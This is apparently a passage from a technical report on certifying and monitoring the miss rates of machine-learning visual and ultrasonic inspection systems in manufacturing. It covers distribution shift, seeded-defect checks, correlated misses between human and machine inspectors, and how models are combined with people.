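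A more direct test is to hold out whole types of defect, and the results so far are mixed. In *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026), detectors were trained on five defective samples and then tested on unknown defects in three-dimensional scans of small fasteners. Older methods had AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.71, in some cases little better than guessing, while the paper's method reached 0.78 to 0.91. This is progress, but an AUROC of 0.91 is far from ensuring a low miss rate at a usable threshold.

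*Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) describes a detector for faulty stretches of data from a particle physics experiment. The developers left out one type of fault at a time, trained on the rest, and counted how many faults of the missing type the detector found. It found 18% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When half of its synthetic training faults came from a generic model of how equipment fails, instead of from the catalogue of known faults, it found 34%, and its detection rate on known types fell by only three percentage points. The percentages won't transfer to images of parts, but inspection systems can be tested the same way, and training them on varied, generic defects can help them find unfamiliar ones.

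Valeo's dataset can be used to test how well an inspection system detects unfamiliar defects on real parts. Of its 1,000 defective test images, 165 show rare defect types that are absent from the training images. Baitieva and colleagues labelled these images so that researchers can score them separately.

A factory can start with its one-off defects, since these are the closest thing it has to a sample of future unfamiliar types. Engineers would remove each of the six from the training data in turn, refit the model, and check whether the system catches that defect at the production threshold. If it catches all six, the upper bound on u is 39%. With a 1% bound on familiar types and an unseen share of 3%, the overall bound then falls from 4.0% to about 2.1%. If the unseen share is 6%, the overall bound is 3.3%. To bring the bound on u down to 10%, the system would have to catch 29 such defects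 without a miss.

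## When production changes: distribution shift and monitoring

A miss rate measured in March can be wrong by September even if nobody has changed the inspection system. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) lists temperature, humidity, lighting, tool wear and new batches of material among the factors that gradually change how good parts look. Production can also change suddenly. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) covers more than 40 months of production data, in which one supplier's modification produced measurements that barely overlapped with the earlier ones.

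**Distribution shift** is any difference between the items or images a system was tested on and those it now inspects. Defect prevalence, the mix of defect types, or the imaging can change, or a new type of defect can appear, and each of these affects the miss rate differently.

### How each change affects the miss rate

Write w_j for the share of defects that belong to type j, and m_j for the share of that type that the system misses. The overall miss rate is

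m = Σ w_j m_j, summed over all types.

Prevalence does not appear in this formula. If a factory makes twice as many defective parts with the same mix of defect types, its escapes double but its miss rate stays the same. If the mix changes, the shares w_j change. A change in the lighting, the camera or the surface of the part alters the m_j, sometimes for every type at once. A new type of defect adds a term whose miss rate nobody has measured.

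Suppose the example factory has two types of defect, and the system misses 0.5% of type A and 30% of type B. At first, B makes up 5% of defects, so the overall miss rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 2%. Then a machine wears, and the factory makes as many B defects as A defects. If the system still misses the same share of each type, the overall miss rate rises to about 15%.

| | Before | After |
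|---|---|---|
| Type A defects a year | 95 | 95 |
| Type B defects a year | 5 | 95 |
| Overall miss rate | 2% | 15% |
| Defective parts caught a year | 98 | 161 |
| Defective parts that escape a year | 2 | 29 |

Escapes rise almost fifteenfold, although the model, camera and threshold are the same and prevalence has not quite doubled. The number of defective parts caught rises by only about two thirds. The caught defects also understate the change in the mix. B is now half of all defects but only 41% of those caught, because the system misses so many B defects.

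These changes tend to occur together. A worn tool usually raises defect prevalence by causing more of one type of defect, and it may also leave a rougher surface that changes the images.

### A network that found nothing in the next weld

In an experiment reported by Elen and colleagues in 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest and Oak Ridge national laboratories measured how much a change of specimen can matter. They trained a neural network to recognise flaws in ultrasonic images of one steel plate with four saw cuts, then tested it on a pipe section with three thermal fatigue cracks. The network missed all 128 images that contained a flaw, but it was still right on 73% of the images because it flagged none of the 352 clean ones. On a different pipe, with three cracks and four saw cuts, the same kind of network detected flaws in 262 of the 270 images that contained them (97%) and flagged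 none of the 327 clean ones.

Those images come from only three flaws in one case and seven in the other, so neither percentage is a good estimate of a miss rate. The difference is still far too large to be noise within a specimen. Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer had run a similar experiment at Oak Ridge, described in *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation* (2023). Their network found 31% of the flaw images from the same pipe section. They noted that the cracks in that section lay on the far side of the weld from the probe, so the sound had to cross the weld, which weakens the signal and adds noise. Two of the cracks were also fairly short.

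They went on to change one thing at a time. The table gives some of their results.

| Difference between the training data and the test data | Flaw images found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A second plate with similar saw cuts | 83% | 5% |
| The second plate, without the usual adjustment for signal gain | 28% | 0% |
| The second plate, without the usual cropping of the images | 0% | 0% |
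| The second plate, scanned with a different type of probe | 0% | 0% |
| The same plate, scanned at 60° after training at 45° | 0% | 0% |
| The same plate, scanned at 45° after training at 60° | 99% | 84% |
| Saw cuts in the second plate, after training on cracks in the pipe section | 100% | 99% |

If someone had forgotten to crop the images, a network that found 83% of the flaw images would have found none, even though the plate, the flaws and the probe were the same.

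More training data of the same kind helped little. When Sun and colleagues doubled the training set by adding the second plate, the network found 95% of the flaw images in the pipe section but flagged half of the clean ones. More varied data helped more. A network trained on the pipe section's cracks flagged 67% and 99% of the clean images from the two plates. After further training on four saw cuts from another pipe, it flagged 9% and 22% of them and still found 89% and 83% of the flaw images.

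Another study involving both laboratories is more encouraging. In *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals*, Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of model on about 500 labelled samples from one of four weld specimens and tested them on the other three. They report good performance across specimens after reducing each scan to a few well-chosen features. They aimed for a model that works on different specimens under one inspection procedure. Sun and colleagues concluded that a model is unlikely to be accurate enough on data collected with a different procedure. The probe, the angle and image preparation therefore belong in the system's operating domain. Four specimens are too few to show how well the method would work on others.

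### Changed lighting and camera position

Researchers have run similar tests on photographs, and they usually report the AUROC.

In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), Efe and Temizel tested detectors of missing, extra or wrongly combined parts on a mix of unaltered images and images made darker or smaller, as if the lamp had dimmed or the camera had moved back. Neither change affects whether the part is correct, but the performance of two of the best detectors fell from 0.977 to 0.681 and from 0.964 to 0.623. These detectors measure how far an image is from the good images they learned from, so many good parts in altered images got higher anomaly scores than a typical defect in an unaltered one.

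The researchers' own system learns to tell good parts from AI-edited pictures of faulty ones taken under the same conditions. It scored 0.932 on the original images and 0.925 on the mixture, although its training included no darkened or shrunken images. The researchers sensibly make no claim about real changes in a factory. Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025) warn in *Robust AD* that artificial changes often fail to capture real variation.

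Artificial changes to images may also exaggerate how much real changes would reduce a detector's performance. When Baitieva and colleagues added noise, blur, shadows and changes of perspective to images of industrial parts, the AUROC of one popular detector, PatchCore, fell from 0.916 to 0.744. Another fell from 0.907 to 0.486, slightly worse than guessing. AUROC fell less for all eight detectors on photographs of aero-engine blades with real changes in background, lighting and camera angle. PatchCore fell from 0.719 to 0.703, though it had less room to fall because it was already doing badly on the unchanged photographs.

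How a benchmark mixes its images also affects its results. Efe and Temizel calculated one AUROC over all their conditions, so dark good parts were compared with bright defective ones. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compares good and defective parts only within the same lighting. Measured this way, overexposure made almost no difference to two versions of one detector, and another lighting change lowered their AUROC by 0.05 and 0.02. Each comparison had only 4 to 12 good images, and the detectors and products were different from Efe and Temizel's. Still, the two results suggest that changed lighting often harms the threshold more than the ranking of parts. If so, the factory could recover much of the loss by resetting the threshold, but to do this safely it would need known defects photographed under the new lighting.

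*SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the detector's input instead. It takes up to eight images of verified good parts from the new batch, works out how they differ from one another at each position, and removes that kind of variation before the detector scores anything. On two benchmarks with deliberate shifts, this raised the average AUROC of seven detectors by 0.138. On two benchmarks without deliberate shifts, the effect was small and mixed. If a defect changes the image in the same way as harmless variation, the method would remove some of the defect's signal. PatchCore improved from 0.687 to 0.836 on one of the benchmarks, which is still far too low for the last check on a dangerous part.

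None of these scores is a miss rate, and a small change in AUROC can accompany a large change in misses. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.974 that caught only 71% of small point defects at its threshold. Across three random splits of the data, its AUROC varied by about 0.006, while the share of defects it caught ranged from 46% to 88%.

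### What can still be certified

The guarantees in earlier sections assume that future defects are exchangeable with the tested ones. Without that assumption, engineers can still prove some guarantees if they can limit how production will change.

If only the mix of defect types changes, a bound on the miss rate that holds for each type also holds for every mix, because a weighted average cannot be larger than its largest term. Suppose the system catches all 299 randomly chosen defects of each of eight types. Its miss rate is then below 1%, with 95% confidence, for any mix of those eight. The engineers need 299 defects of each type, but they can use the same standard for each test as they would for a single type. A system that misses more than 1% of some type has less than a 5% chance of passing the test for that type, and so less than a 5% chance of passing all eight.

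A single defect type with few examples can make this bound too loose to be useful. If the factory has only ten examples of type B and the system catches them all, the upper bound on the miss rate for B is still 26%, and so is the bound for the worst mix. The engineers can get a tighter bound if they can justify a limit on B's share of defects. If that share will never exceed 20%, and the bound for everything else is 1%, the overall bound is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 26%, or 6%. Each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, and both have to hold, so the confidence in the overall bound is at least 90%.

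When the new mix is known, engineers can reweight the results of an old test. Suppose a random sample of 299 defects included 284 of type A and 15 of type B, and the system caught them all. For the original mix, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If B now makes up half of all defects, the worst case consistent with that result is that the system never misses A and misses 18% of B, so the bound rises to 9%. A test with 150 defects of each type, all caught, would have given a bound of 1% for the half-and-half mix and 2% for any mix. A factory that expects its mix to change should therefore test similar numbers of each type rather than match today's proportions.

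A cruder rule works when nobody can list the defect types. If no type's share of all defects grows to more than k times its share in the test population, the new miss rate is at most k times the old one. In the worked case, B's share grew tenfold, so the rule limits the new miss rate to 20%, ten times the original 2%. The actual rate was 15%. To stay below 1% after any tenfold change, the system would need an initial miss rate below 0.1%, and showing that takes 2,995 defects.

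Both the reweighted bound and the cruder rule assume that defects of a given kind look the same as they did in the test. If the imaging changes, the factory has to collect new images. This is much easier if it has kept the 299 defective parts from the test, since it can photograph them with the new camera in an afternoon. This is a fair test of the new setup, provided that nobody has used those parts to adjust it.

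No bound on an inspection system's error rate holds under every possible change in production. Any system that does not reject every part will pass some kind of image. If every future defect produced an image of that kind, for example because the cracks all lay beneath a clean surface, the system would miss them all, whatever its test result. More of the same testing would not help, because the test contained no such defects. The same limit applies to guarantees about false rejects. Deng sets thresholds from the scores of good parts, and can support a 1% false-reject limit with 95% confidence from 299 of them, but notes that this guarantee does not extend to dependent batches or to a shift in the data.

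### Watching what can be seen

Nobody sees a miss when it happens, so operators have to monitor things that tend to change along with the miss rate.

The most direct thing to monitor is the system's own settings. In Oak Ridge's experiments, the changes that reduced detection to zero included a different probe, a different beam angle and different image cropping. Without any statistics, a plant can record these settings and refuse to inspect when one is outside the tested range.

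Other changes show up only in the images. Software can track the images' brightness and sharpness, the features the model calculates, or the model's scores. Baitieva and colleagues point out that most anomaly detectors could also detect drift, since they respond to anything unfamiliar. Statistical significance is a poor basis for an alarm because the illustrative factory takes images of 27,000 parts a day, so even a trivial change will be significant. It is better to dim the lamp on purpose, photograph known defects at each setting, and set the alarm threshold well before the point where the system starts to miss them.

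The monitoring software should compare new images with images from the time of the validation test. If it compares this week with last week, it can miss a slow change. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) recommends refreshing the detector's reference images on a schedule, because yarn lots and dye batches change what a normal carpet looks like. Refreshing them is reasonable for detection, but the factory should also keep the original images, and the refreshed detector is a different system from the one the factory tested.

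Monitoring the images reveals almost nothing about defects, because 99,999 of every 100,000 parts are good. To notice a change in the mix of defect types, someone has to confirm and classify the parts that the system flags. In the worked case, the factory would go from catching about one type B defect every 15 weeks to more than one a week. Engineers who looked only at the total number of flagged parts, about 100,000 a year, would not notice 63 more. If the system misses every defect of a new type, even careful classification of flagged parts will not reveal it, and the factory depends on later checks, teardown and customer returns.

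### False rejects as an early warning

ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), a guide from the European nuclear inspection network, suggests monitoring the false-reject rate. A model usually performs worse on data unlike its training data, and an inspection has far more chances to flag a good area than to miss a flaw, so the decline should first appear as extra false rejects. With a 1% false-reject rate, the illustrative factory flags about 270 good parts a day, give or take 16. If the rate rose to 1.5%, it would flag about 405, and the change would be obvious within a day.

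The warning works if a change affects good and defective parts alike, but some changes affect them differently. Suppose the scores of good and defective parts follow separate bell curves with the same spread, and the threshold gives a 1% false-reject rate and a 2% miss rate. The table shows what happens if the threshold stays fixed.

| Change | False-reject rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% |
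| Noisier images spread both sets of scores by 30% | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| All scores rise by half a standard deviation | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| All scores fall by half a standard deviation | 0.2% | 6% |
| Defects become fainter, closing 18% of the gap between the two averages | 1% | 10% |

Noise has the effect ENIQ predicts. When all scores rise, the alarm goes off even though the system is missing fewer defects. When all scores fall, the miss rate triples while the false-reject rate drops, and a plant might mistake that drop for an improvement. When only the defects become fainter, the miss rate rises fivefold with no warning. This could happen if the camera is slightly out of focus and good surfaces have little detail to lose.

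Oak Ridge's results include both kinds of failure. Changing the beam angle from 60° to 45° made the network flag 84% of clean images, which would be obvious to operators. Changing it from 45° to 60° made the network miss every defect and make no false calls. Operators should therefore treat an unexplained fall in false calls as seriously as a rise. The carpet guide likewise treats any sudden change in a model's flag rate as a reason to investigate. A system that hardly ever makes false calls can't provide this warning, because its false-call rate has almost no room to fall.

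A software update can also change the false-reject rate while production stays the same, as happened with the newer version of the weld model that Elen describes, so the plant needs a new baseline after every update.

The greatest danger may be how people respond to the alarm. Suppose noisier images have raised the false-reject rate to 3.7%, and an engineer under pressure to keep the line moving raises the threshold until the rate is back to 1%. In the bell-curve example, this increases the miss rate from 5.7% to 15%, yet the monitoring chart looks normal again. Nobody should change the threshold in response to false rejects without first running known defects through the system.

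### Running known defects through the line

Seeding is the only one of these methods that measures misses directly. The number of seeded parts needed depends on how large a rise in the miss rate the factory wants to detect. Suppose the system normally misses 2% of defects and the factory wants to know if that reaches 10%. The factory runs a fixed number of known defects through the system and raises an alarm if it misses too many.

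| Known defects run | Misses that trigger the alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 2% | Chance of an alarm at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 3 or more | 4.9% | 79% |
| 65 | 4 or more | 4.1% | 90% |
| 89 | 5 or more | 3.3% | 95% |
| 140 | 10 or more | 0.06% | 90% |

One check needs about 65 defects to detect a fivefold rise in the miss rate. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299, but a rise that large is easier to detect. A weekly check with a 4% chance of a false alarm would raise about two a year, however, and people soon ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. With 140 defects per check, even a daily check would raise a false alarm only about once in five years.

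The factory could also run three parts with known defects through the system each day and reach 65 in about three weeks. In that time, about six natural defects would occur, and a miss rate of 10% instead of 2% would let through an average of about 0.5 more defective parts. The delay is therefore tolerable unless the fault also makes defects more common.

The table assumes that the known defects are a random sample and that each result is independent. In practice, the factory will reuse the same parts, and a frozen model gives each part nearly the same score every time. If the system caught all 65 last week, it will probably catch all 65 today. Repeating the check gives no new evidence about the overall miss rate, but it is very sensitive to changes in the imaging, especially if the engineers record scores as well as catches and misses. If ten parts all score below their usual medians on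 the same day, the chance of this happening by accident is about 1 in 1,000, and the engineers can act before the system misses any of them.

The choice of parts matters more than their number. The set should include defects that score only just above the threshold, since the system will miss these first. Many factories would naturally pick badly damaged parts, but the system can keep catching those after it starts missing less obvious defects. In the bell-curve example, suppose obvious defects score on average six standard deviations above good parts, compared with 4.4 for ordinary defects. After the change that raises the ordinary miss rate to 10%, the system still catches more than 99% of the obvious ones. The parts themselves also need regular checks, because dust, corrosion and handling can make an old defect easier to see.

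Re-inspecting known defects reveals a change in the camera, the lighting or the software, but not a change in what the factory makes. The defects' scores will stay the same if type B becomes ten times as common or a new type appears.

After an alarm, every part the system has passed since the last successful check is suspect, because the system may have started missing defects at any time since then. That is up to 190,000 parts with a weekly check, and about 9,000 with a check at the start of each eight-hour shift. A factory that cannot recall shipped parts needs to hold each part until the next check succeeds.

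## Combining machine and human inspectors

A factory can add a second inspection instead of improving the first. If a machine misses 1% of defects and a person who checks the same parts also misses 1%, multiplying the rates suggests that only 1 defect in 10,000 gets past both. SMT007 Magazine's *Solving for the Limits of Human Visual Inspection* gives the popular figures that one full visual inspection catches about 87% of defects and three catch 99.7%. Cubing a 13% miss rate gives nearly the same result.

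Multiplying the two inspectors' miss rates gives the pair's miss rate only if their misses are independent. Without that assumption, if each inspector misses 1% of defects, the pair could miss up to 1%. Multiplying is attractive because it requires much less testing. Showing that each inspector misses less than 1% takes 299 known defects, while showing directly that the pair misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956.

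### Why inspectors miss the same defects

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they had separate teams write the same program in the hope that the versions would fail independently. Experiments showed that the versions tended to fail on the same inputs, and Eckhardt and Lee explained why in 1985. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the same mathematics to procedures for finding faults, which are much closer to inspection.

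Let θ be a defect's difficulty, the chance that a randomly chosen inspector misses it. If two inspectors work separately, the chance that both miss this particular defect is θ². Over all defects, the joint miss rate is therefore the average of the squared difficulty:

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Multiplying the two miss rates gives only the first term on the right. Since a variance is never negative, the true joint rate is at least that product, and equals it only if every defect is equally difficult.

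Suppose 90% of defects are easy and 10% are difficult.

| Defects | Share of all defects | Missed by one inspector | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Difficult | 10% | 20% | 4% |
| All | 100% | 2.09% | 0.40% |

If two inspectors' misses were independent, both would miss 0.044% of defects. The true rate is about nine times that, because nearly all the defects the first inspector misses are difficult ones, and the second inspector misses 19% of them instead of 2%. A third inspector lowers the rate to 0.08%, which is still almost 90 times what it would be if all three inspectors' misses were independent.

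Two inspectors who each miss 1% of defects would together miss 1 in 10,000 if their misses were independent, but they can miss far more. If 5% of defects are hard to spot, and each inspector independently has a 20% chance of missing each of those and always catches the rest, the pair misses 1 defect in 500. If the 1% that each inspector misses are defects that don't show in the images, the pair misses 1 in 100, and so would ten inspectors looking at the same images.

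How far this matters depends on how much difficulty varies. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) gives preliminary results from Sandia National Laboratories, where inspectors of parts for nuclear weapons were right about 10% of the time on some types of defect and about 90% on others. The weld study by Xia and colleagues also found large differences in difficulty between cracks. In simpler tasks the differences can be small. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi) describes experiments in which people looking for a letter T among Ls missed 5–10% of the Ts. Missing a T once hardly changed the chance of missing it again in the same display. A second look can therefore catch a defect missed through momentary inattention, but it helps much less with a faint one.

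The formula assumes that two inspectors share no cause of error apart from the defect itself, which can also be too optimistic. Researchers for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reviewed incidents in ultrasonic inspection, interviewed examiners, and found that organisational, group and environmental factors combine with individual ones to produce errors. Two people on the same rushed night shift may both miss a defect that either would have caught on a quiet morning.

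A factory can measure how often a person misses the same defects as its machine by giving the person defects that the machine has missed. If the person catches 29 out of 29, the factory can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 10% of such defects. If the machine misses 1% of all defects, the joint miss rate is then below 0.1%. But a machine with a 1% miss rate has to inspect about 2,900 defects to produce 29 misses, which is nearly the 2,995 needed to test the machine and person together. This method therefore reduces testing only if the factory already has a stock of missed defects, for example from customer returns.

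### When a different method does better

In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the result to two inspectors who use different methods, and so may find different defects difficult. Write θ_A and θ_B for a defect's difficulty under each method. The joint miss rate is

mean of θ_A × θ_B = (mean of θ_A)(mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the same defects are difficult for both methods. It is negative if the defects that are difficult for one are easier for the other, and the pair then misses fewer defects than independence predicts. In the invented example, if the second inspector uses ultrasound, which also misses 2.09% of defects but for which a different tenth are difficult to detect, the joint miss rate is about 0.004%. That is a tenth of what independence predicts and a hundredth of the rate for two inspectors using the same method.

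Littlewood and colleagues calculated the effect from an experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters trained computer science students either to read the code or to test the running program, and put eight known faults into each of two programs. The results came from 27 code readers and 36 testers. The table shows the expected share of faults that both people in a pair would miss, calculated from how many people in each group missed each fault.

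| Combination | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if their misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Pairing one code reader with one tester was the best combination for both programs, but it did better than independence would predict only for Program 2. Four of the sixteen faults involved the codes for the directions in which trains may cross a section of track. Code readers missed 70% of these and testers missed 29%. On the other faults, code readers missed 33% and testers missed 55%. The results show that a negative covariance is possible, but with only eight faults per program, they are poor evidence of its usual size.

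If two inspections by method A would miss as many defects as two by method B, then one by each would miss no more than either pair, whatever the sign of the covariance. A factory choosing between a second camera and an ultrasonic probe of similar quality should therefore prefer the probe.

Buying a second model from another supplier may not provide an independent check. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compares 48 AI-written versions of a program, produced with various combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent, and the versions that failed together often came from different tools and languages. Two inspection networks trained on the same archive of rejects and scoring the same camera images are also likely to miss some of the same defects.

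A factory often knows which defects people find difficult but not which ones its model misses. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* derives a cautious bound for a similar case, a safety system with one software channel and one hardware channel. The bound needs only the software's overall failure probability and information about how difficulty varies for the hardware. For inspection, the worst case is that all the model's misses are among the defects people find most difficult. If a person misses 20% of the most difficult tenth of defects and 0.1% of the rest, and the model misses 1% overall, the joint miss rate is at most 0.2%. Engineers can defend this figure, although it is 20 times the 1 in 10,000 that people hope for.

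### How often people miss defects

The hoped-for rate of 1 in 10,000 also assumes that a person misses only 1% of defects. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues) gives a minimum error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for very simple accept-or-reject decisions, but 20–30% for most inspection tasks, with misses more common than false rejects. It cites detection rates of around 50% for liquid penetrant testing, in which a dye makes surface cracks visible. The 20–30% figure comes from a 1975 source and covers so many different tasks that it is only a rough guide to any one of them.

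In See's Sandia study, *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex examined 140 parts for eight types of defect. They missed 15% of the defective parts and wrongly rejected 35% of the good ones.

The researchers also tested a less labor-intensive form of double inspection, in which a second inspector rechecked only the parts that the first had judged with low or medium confidence. Preliminary results suggested that this might help, but in their final analysis the researchers found it neither effective nor efficient. One likely reason is that parts the first inspector misjudged with high confidence were never rechecked.

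### When defects are rare

A person's miss rate, unlike a frozen model's, also rises as targets become rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated X-ray images of baggage. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a mobile game about airport security found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of that gap may arise because players had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

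Researchers disagree about why rarity has this effect. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that many misses are hasty responses. People answer faster after seeing many images with no target, and participants who could correct their last answer caught their mistakes.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity makes people demand more evidence before they report a target, which is like raising a machine's reject threshold. Rarity does not reliably reduce their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

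The effect was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right. Factory inspectors rarely get such prompt feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the problem for them. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, which may reflect publication bias. However, most of the experiments had targets in 2–5% of images, and the illustrative factory has defects in 0.001% of parts, which is too far outside that range to extrapolate people's miss rate with confidence.

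A third explanation for why people miss rare targets is that their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rarity effect. The result relies on people's own reports, and the researchers did not control when attention drifted, so something else, such as fatigue, could have caused both the drifting and the misses.

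The remedy depends on the cause. A button for undoing the last decision would help with hasty responses, while shorter shifts would help more with wandering attention. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Seeding a line with known defects is a good way to measure human inspectors, but these results suggest it may not improve their performance.

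The rarity of defects also makes an ordinary test of human inspectors misleading. If half the test parts are defective, the test measures inspectors under the conditions that led to 7% misses in the baggage experiment, but they will work under conditions at least as hard as those that led to 30%. A fair test requires hiding a few known defects in normal production without telling the inspectors when.

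### Four ways of using a model

ENIQ, the European nuclear inspection network, distinguishes four ways to use a model. They differ in what the human inspector sees, and therefore in whose failure to spot a defect would let it escape.

| Use of the model | What the person examines | How a defect escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | Everything, before seeing the model's result | Both miss it, or someone wrongly dismisses the model's finding |
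| Alert | Everything, with the model's marks | The person passes it, whether or not the model marked it |
| Filter | Only what the model flags | The model misses it, or the person dismisses the flag |
| Sole inspector | Nothing | The model misses it |

**Second reader.** The person inspects everything, and the model then checks the same data. This is the most cautious arrangement, because a miss by the model leaves the person's result unchanged. It is also the only one of the four that gives separate counts for the person and the machine, which capture-recapture needs. The plant has to decide what happens when the person and the model disagree. If the person who did the inspection also settles disagreements, they may explain away the model's finding, as the inspectors of the PW4000 fan blades explained away warm spots.

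The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025), a research organisation funded largely by power companies, advises that, after training, plants can use its ultrasonic inspection model as a backup without qualification. ENIQ acknowledges the argument for this but concludes that a model needs qualification however a plant uses it, because its results can influence the inspector even when the two analyses are meant to be independent. ENIQ's caution seems right unless the plant records the inspector's decision before revealing the model's. Even then, inspectors who know that a model will check their work may look less carefully.

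**Alert.** The person still examines everything, but the model marks suspicious areas. ENIQ assigns responsibility to the person, and requires qualification because the marks affect what the person finds. Let m be the model's miss rate, h₁ the share of marked defects that the person passes, and h₀ the share of unmarked defects that the person passes. The miss rate of the combination is

m h₀ + (1 − m) h₁.

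Suppose a person working alone misses 15% of defects. With the model's help, they miss 5% of the defects it marks and 40% of those it doesn't. If the model misses 2% of defects, the combined miss rate is 5.7%. If it misses 30%, for example after production has changed, the combined rate is 15.5%, slightly worse than the person alone.

So h₀ is the number to worry about, and a test with a good model measures it badly because few defects go unmarked. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and Strigini measured how errors in computer-aided detection (CAD) affect people who read breast X-rays. Twenty readers judged 60 cases with the computer's marks, and 19 others judged the same cases without them. Half the cases had cancer, and the researchers chose these so that the computer's output was wrong for half of them. The readers who saw the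 marks found fewer cancers, and the difference was largest for cancers the computer had failed to mark.

The experiment suggests that people treat the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing is there. It does not show that such tools do harm overall, because the groups contained different readers and the tool was wrong more often than any useful product would be.

An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms with and without computer support. The support slightly helped less skilled readers find easier cancers, but the most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult ones when they used it. If industrial inspectors respond the same way, a model could cause a plant's best inspectors to miss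 more of the difficult defects, where the plant needs them most. A plant can check this by giving its inspectors parts with known defects that the model does not mark.

**Filter.** The model examines everything, and the person sees only what it flags. Here the person cannot correct the model's misses but can add their own, so the miss rate is

m + (1 − m) h₁.

The illustrative factory's system flags 98 of the year's 100 defective parts, along with about 100,000 good ones. If the factory scraps every flagged part, two defective parts escape. If inspectors who perform like Sandia's recheck the flagged parts, they save about 65,000 good parts from scrap but pass another 15 defective ones, so 17 escape. Defects are also rare enough among the flagged parts that the inspectors would do worse than in an ordinary test, and at a 30% miss rate, 31 defective parts would escape. For a defect that can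 kill, scrapping the flagged parts or rechecking them by a different method may be better.

Nuclear plants have a stronger reason to filter, because otherwise people must read everything. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) describes the ultrasonic inspection of the 60 to 80 openings in a reactor's lid, which produces the equivalent of four miles of data. Signs of a problem may take up a quarter of an inch, about one part in a million. In field trials at American plants, EPRI's model flagged about 3% of the data, and in one trial the review took about four hours instead of four days. If the model flags the quarter inch, the analyst has to search only about 1/33 as much data to find it, which should reduce both fatigue and the tendency to miss signs because they are rare. But the trials' headline figures measure time saved and do not show how many flaws people or the model missed.

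In 2025 the Ringhals plant in Sweden used the model in two consecutive outages to screen all the data before analysts saw it. The analysts did not trust it at first and read all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and the plant relied on it from the start of the second outage.

Those few days of checking are weak evidence, however, because almost all the unflagged data would be clean even if the model couldn't detect flaws at all. The blind test is better evidence, because the model had to find every flaw in the test samples before the plant could use it. The speed of the change also suggests that a plant can't count on people to keep rereading everything once they trust a model, even if the procedure requires it.

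Some filters refer cases to a person only when the model is unsure. Wiggerthale and Reich (2025), in *Human in the Loop Visual Inspection for Safety Critical Systems*, inspect steel surfaces with several different models and ask a person to decide when the models disagree or are uncertain. They report that the system's safety mechanisms identified every wrong prediction. On new data this would hold only if the models never confidently made the same mistake, and the evidence on dependent failures gives little reason to expect that.

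When the model is the sole inspector, the evidence has to cover its whole task. In nuclear inspection, this means finding a flaw, locating it, identifying its nature and measuring its size, and ENIQ requires qualification of all four. Removing people from the decision also removes their false rejects and the misses they add by dismissing correct flags. If the model misses 2% of defects, acting on every flag keeps the miss rate at 2%, while letting a person overrule flags raises it each time they dismiss a real defect.

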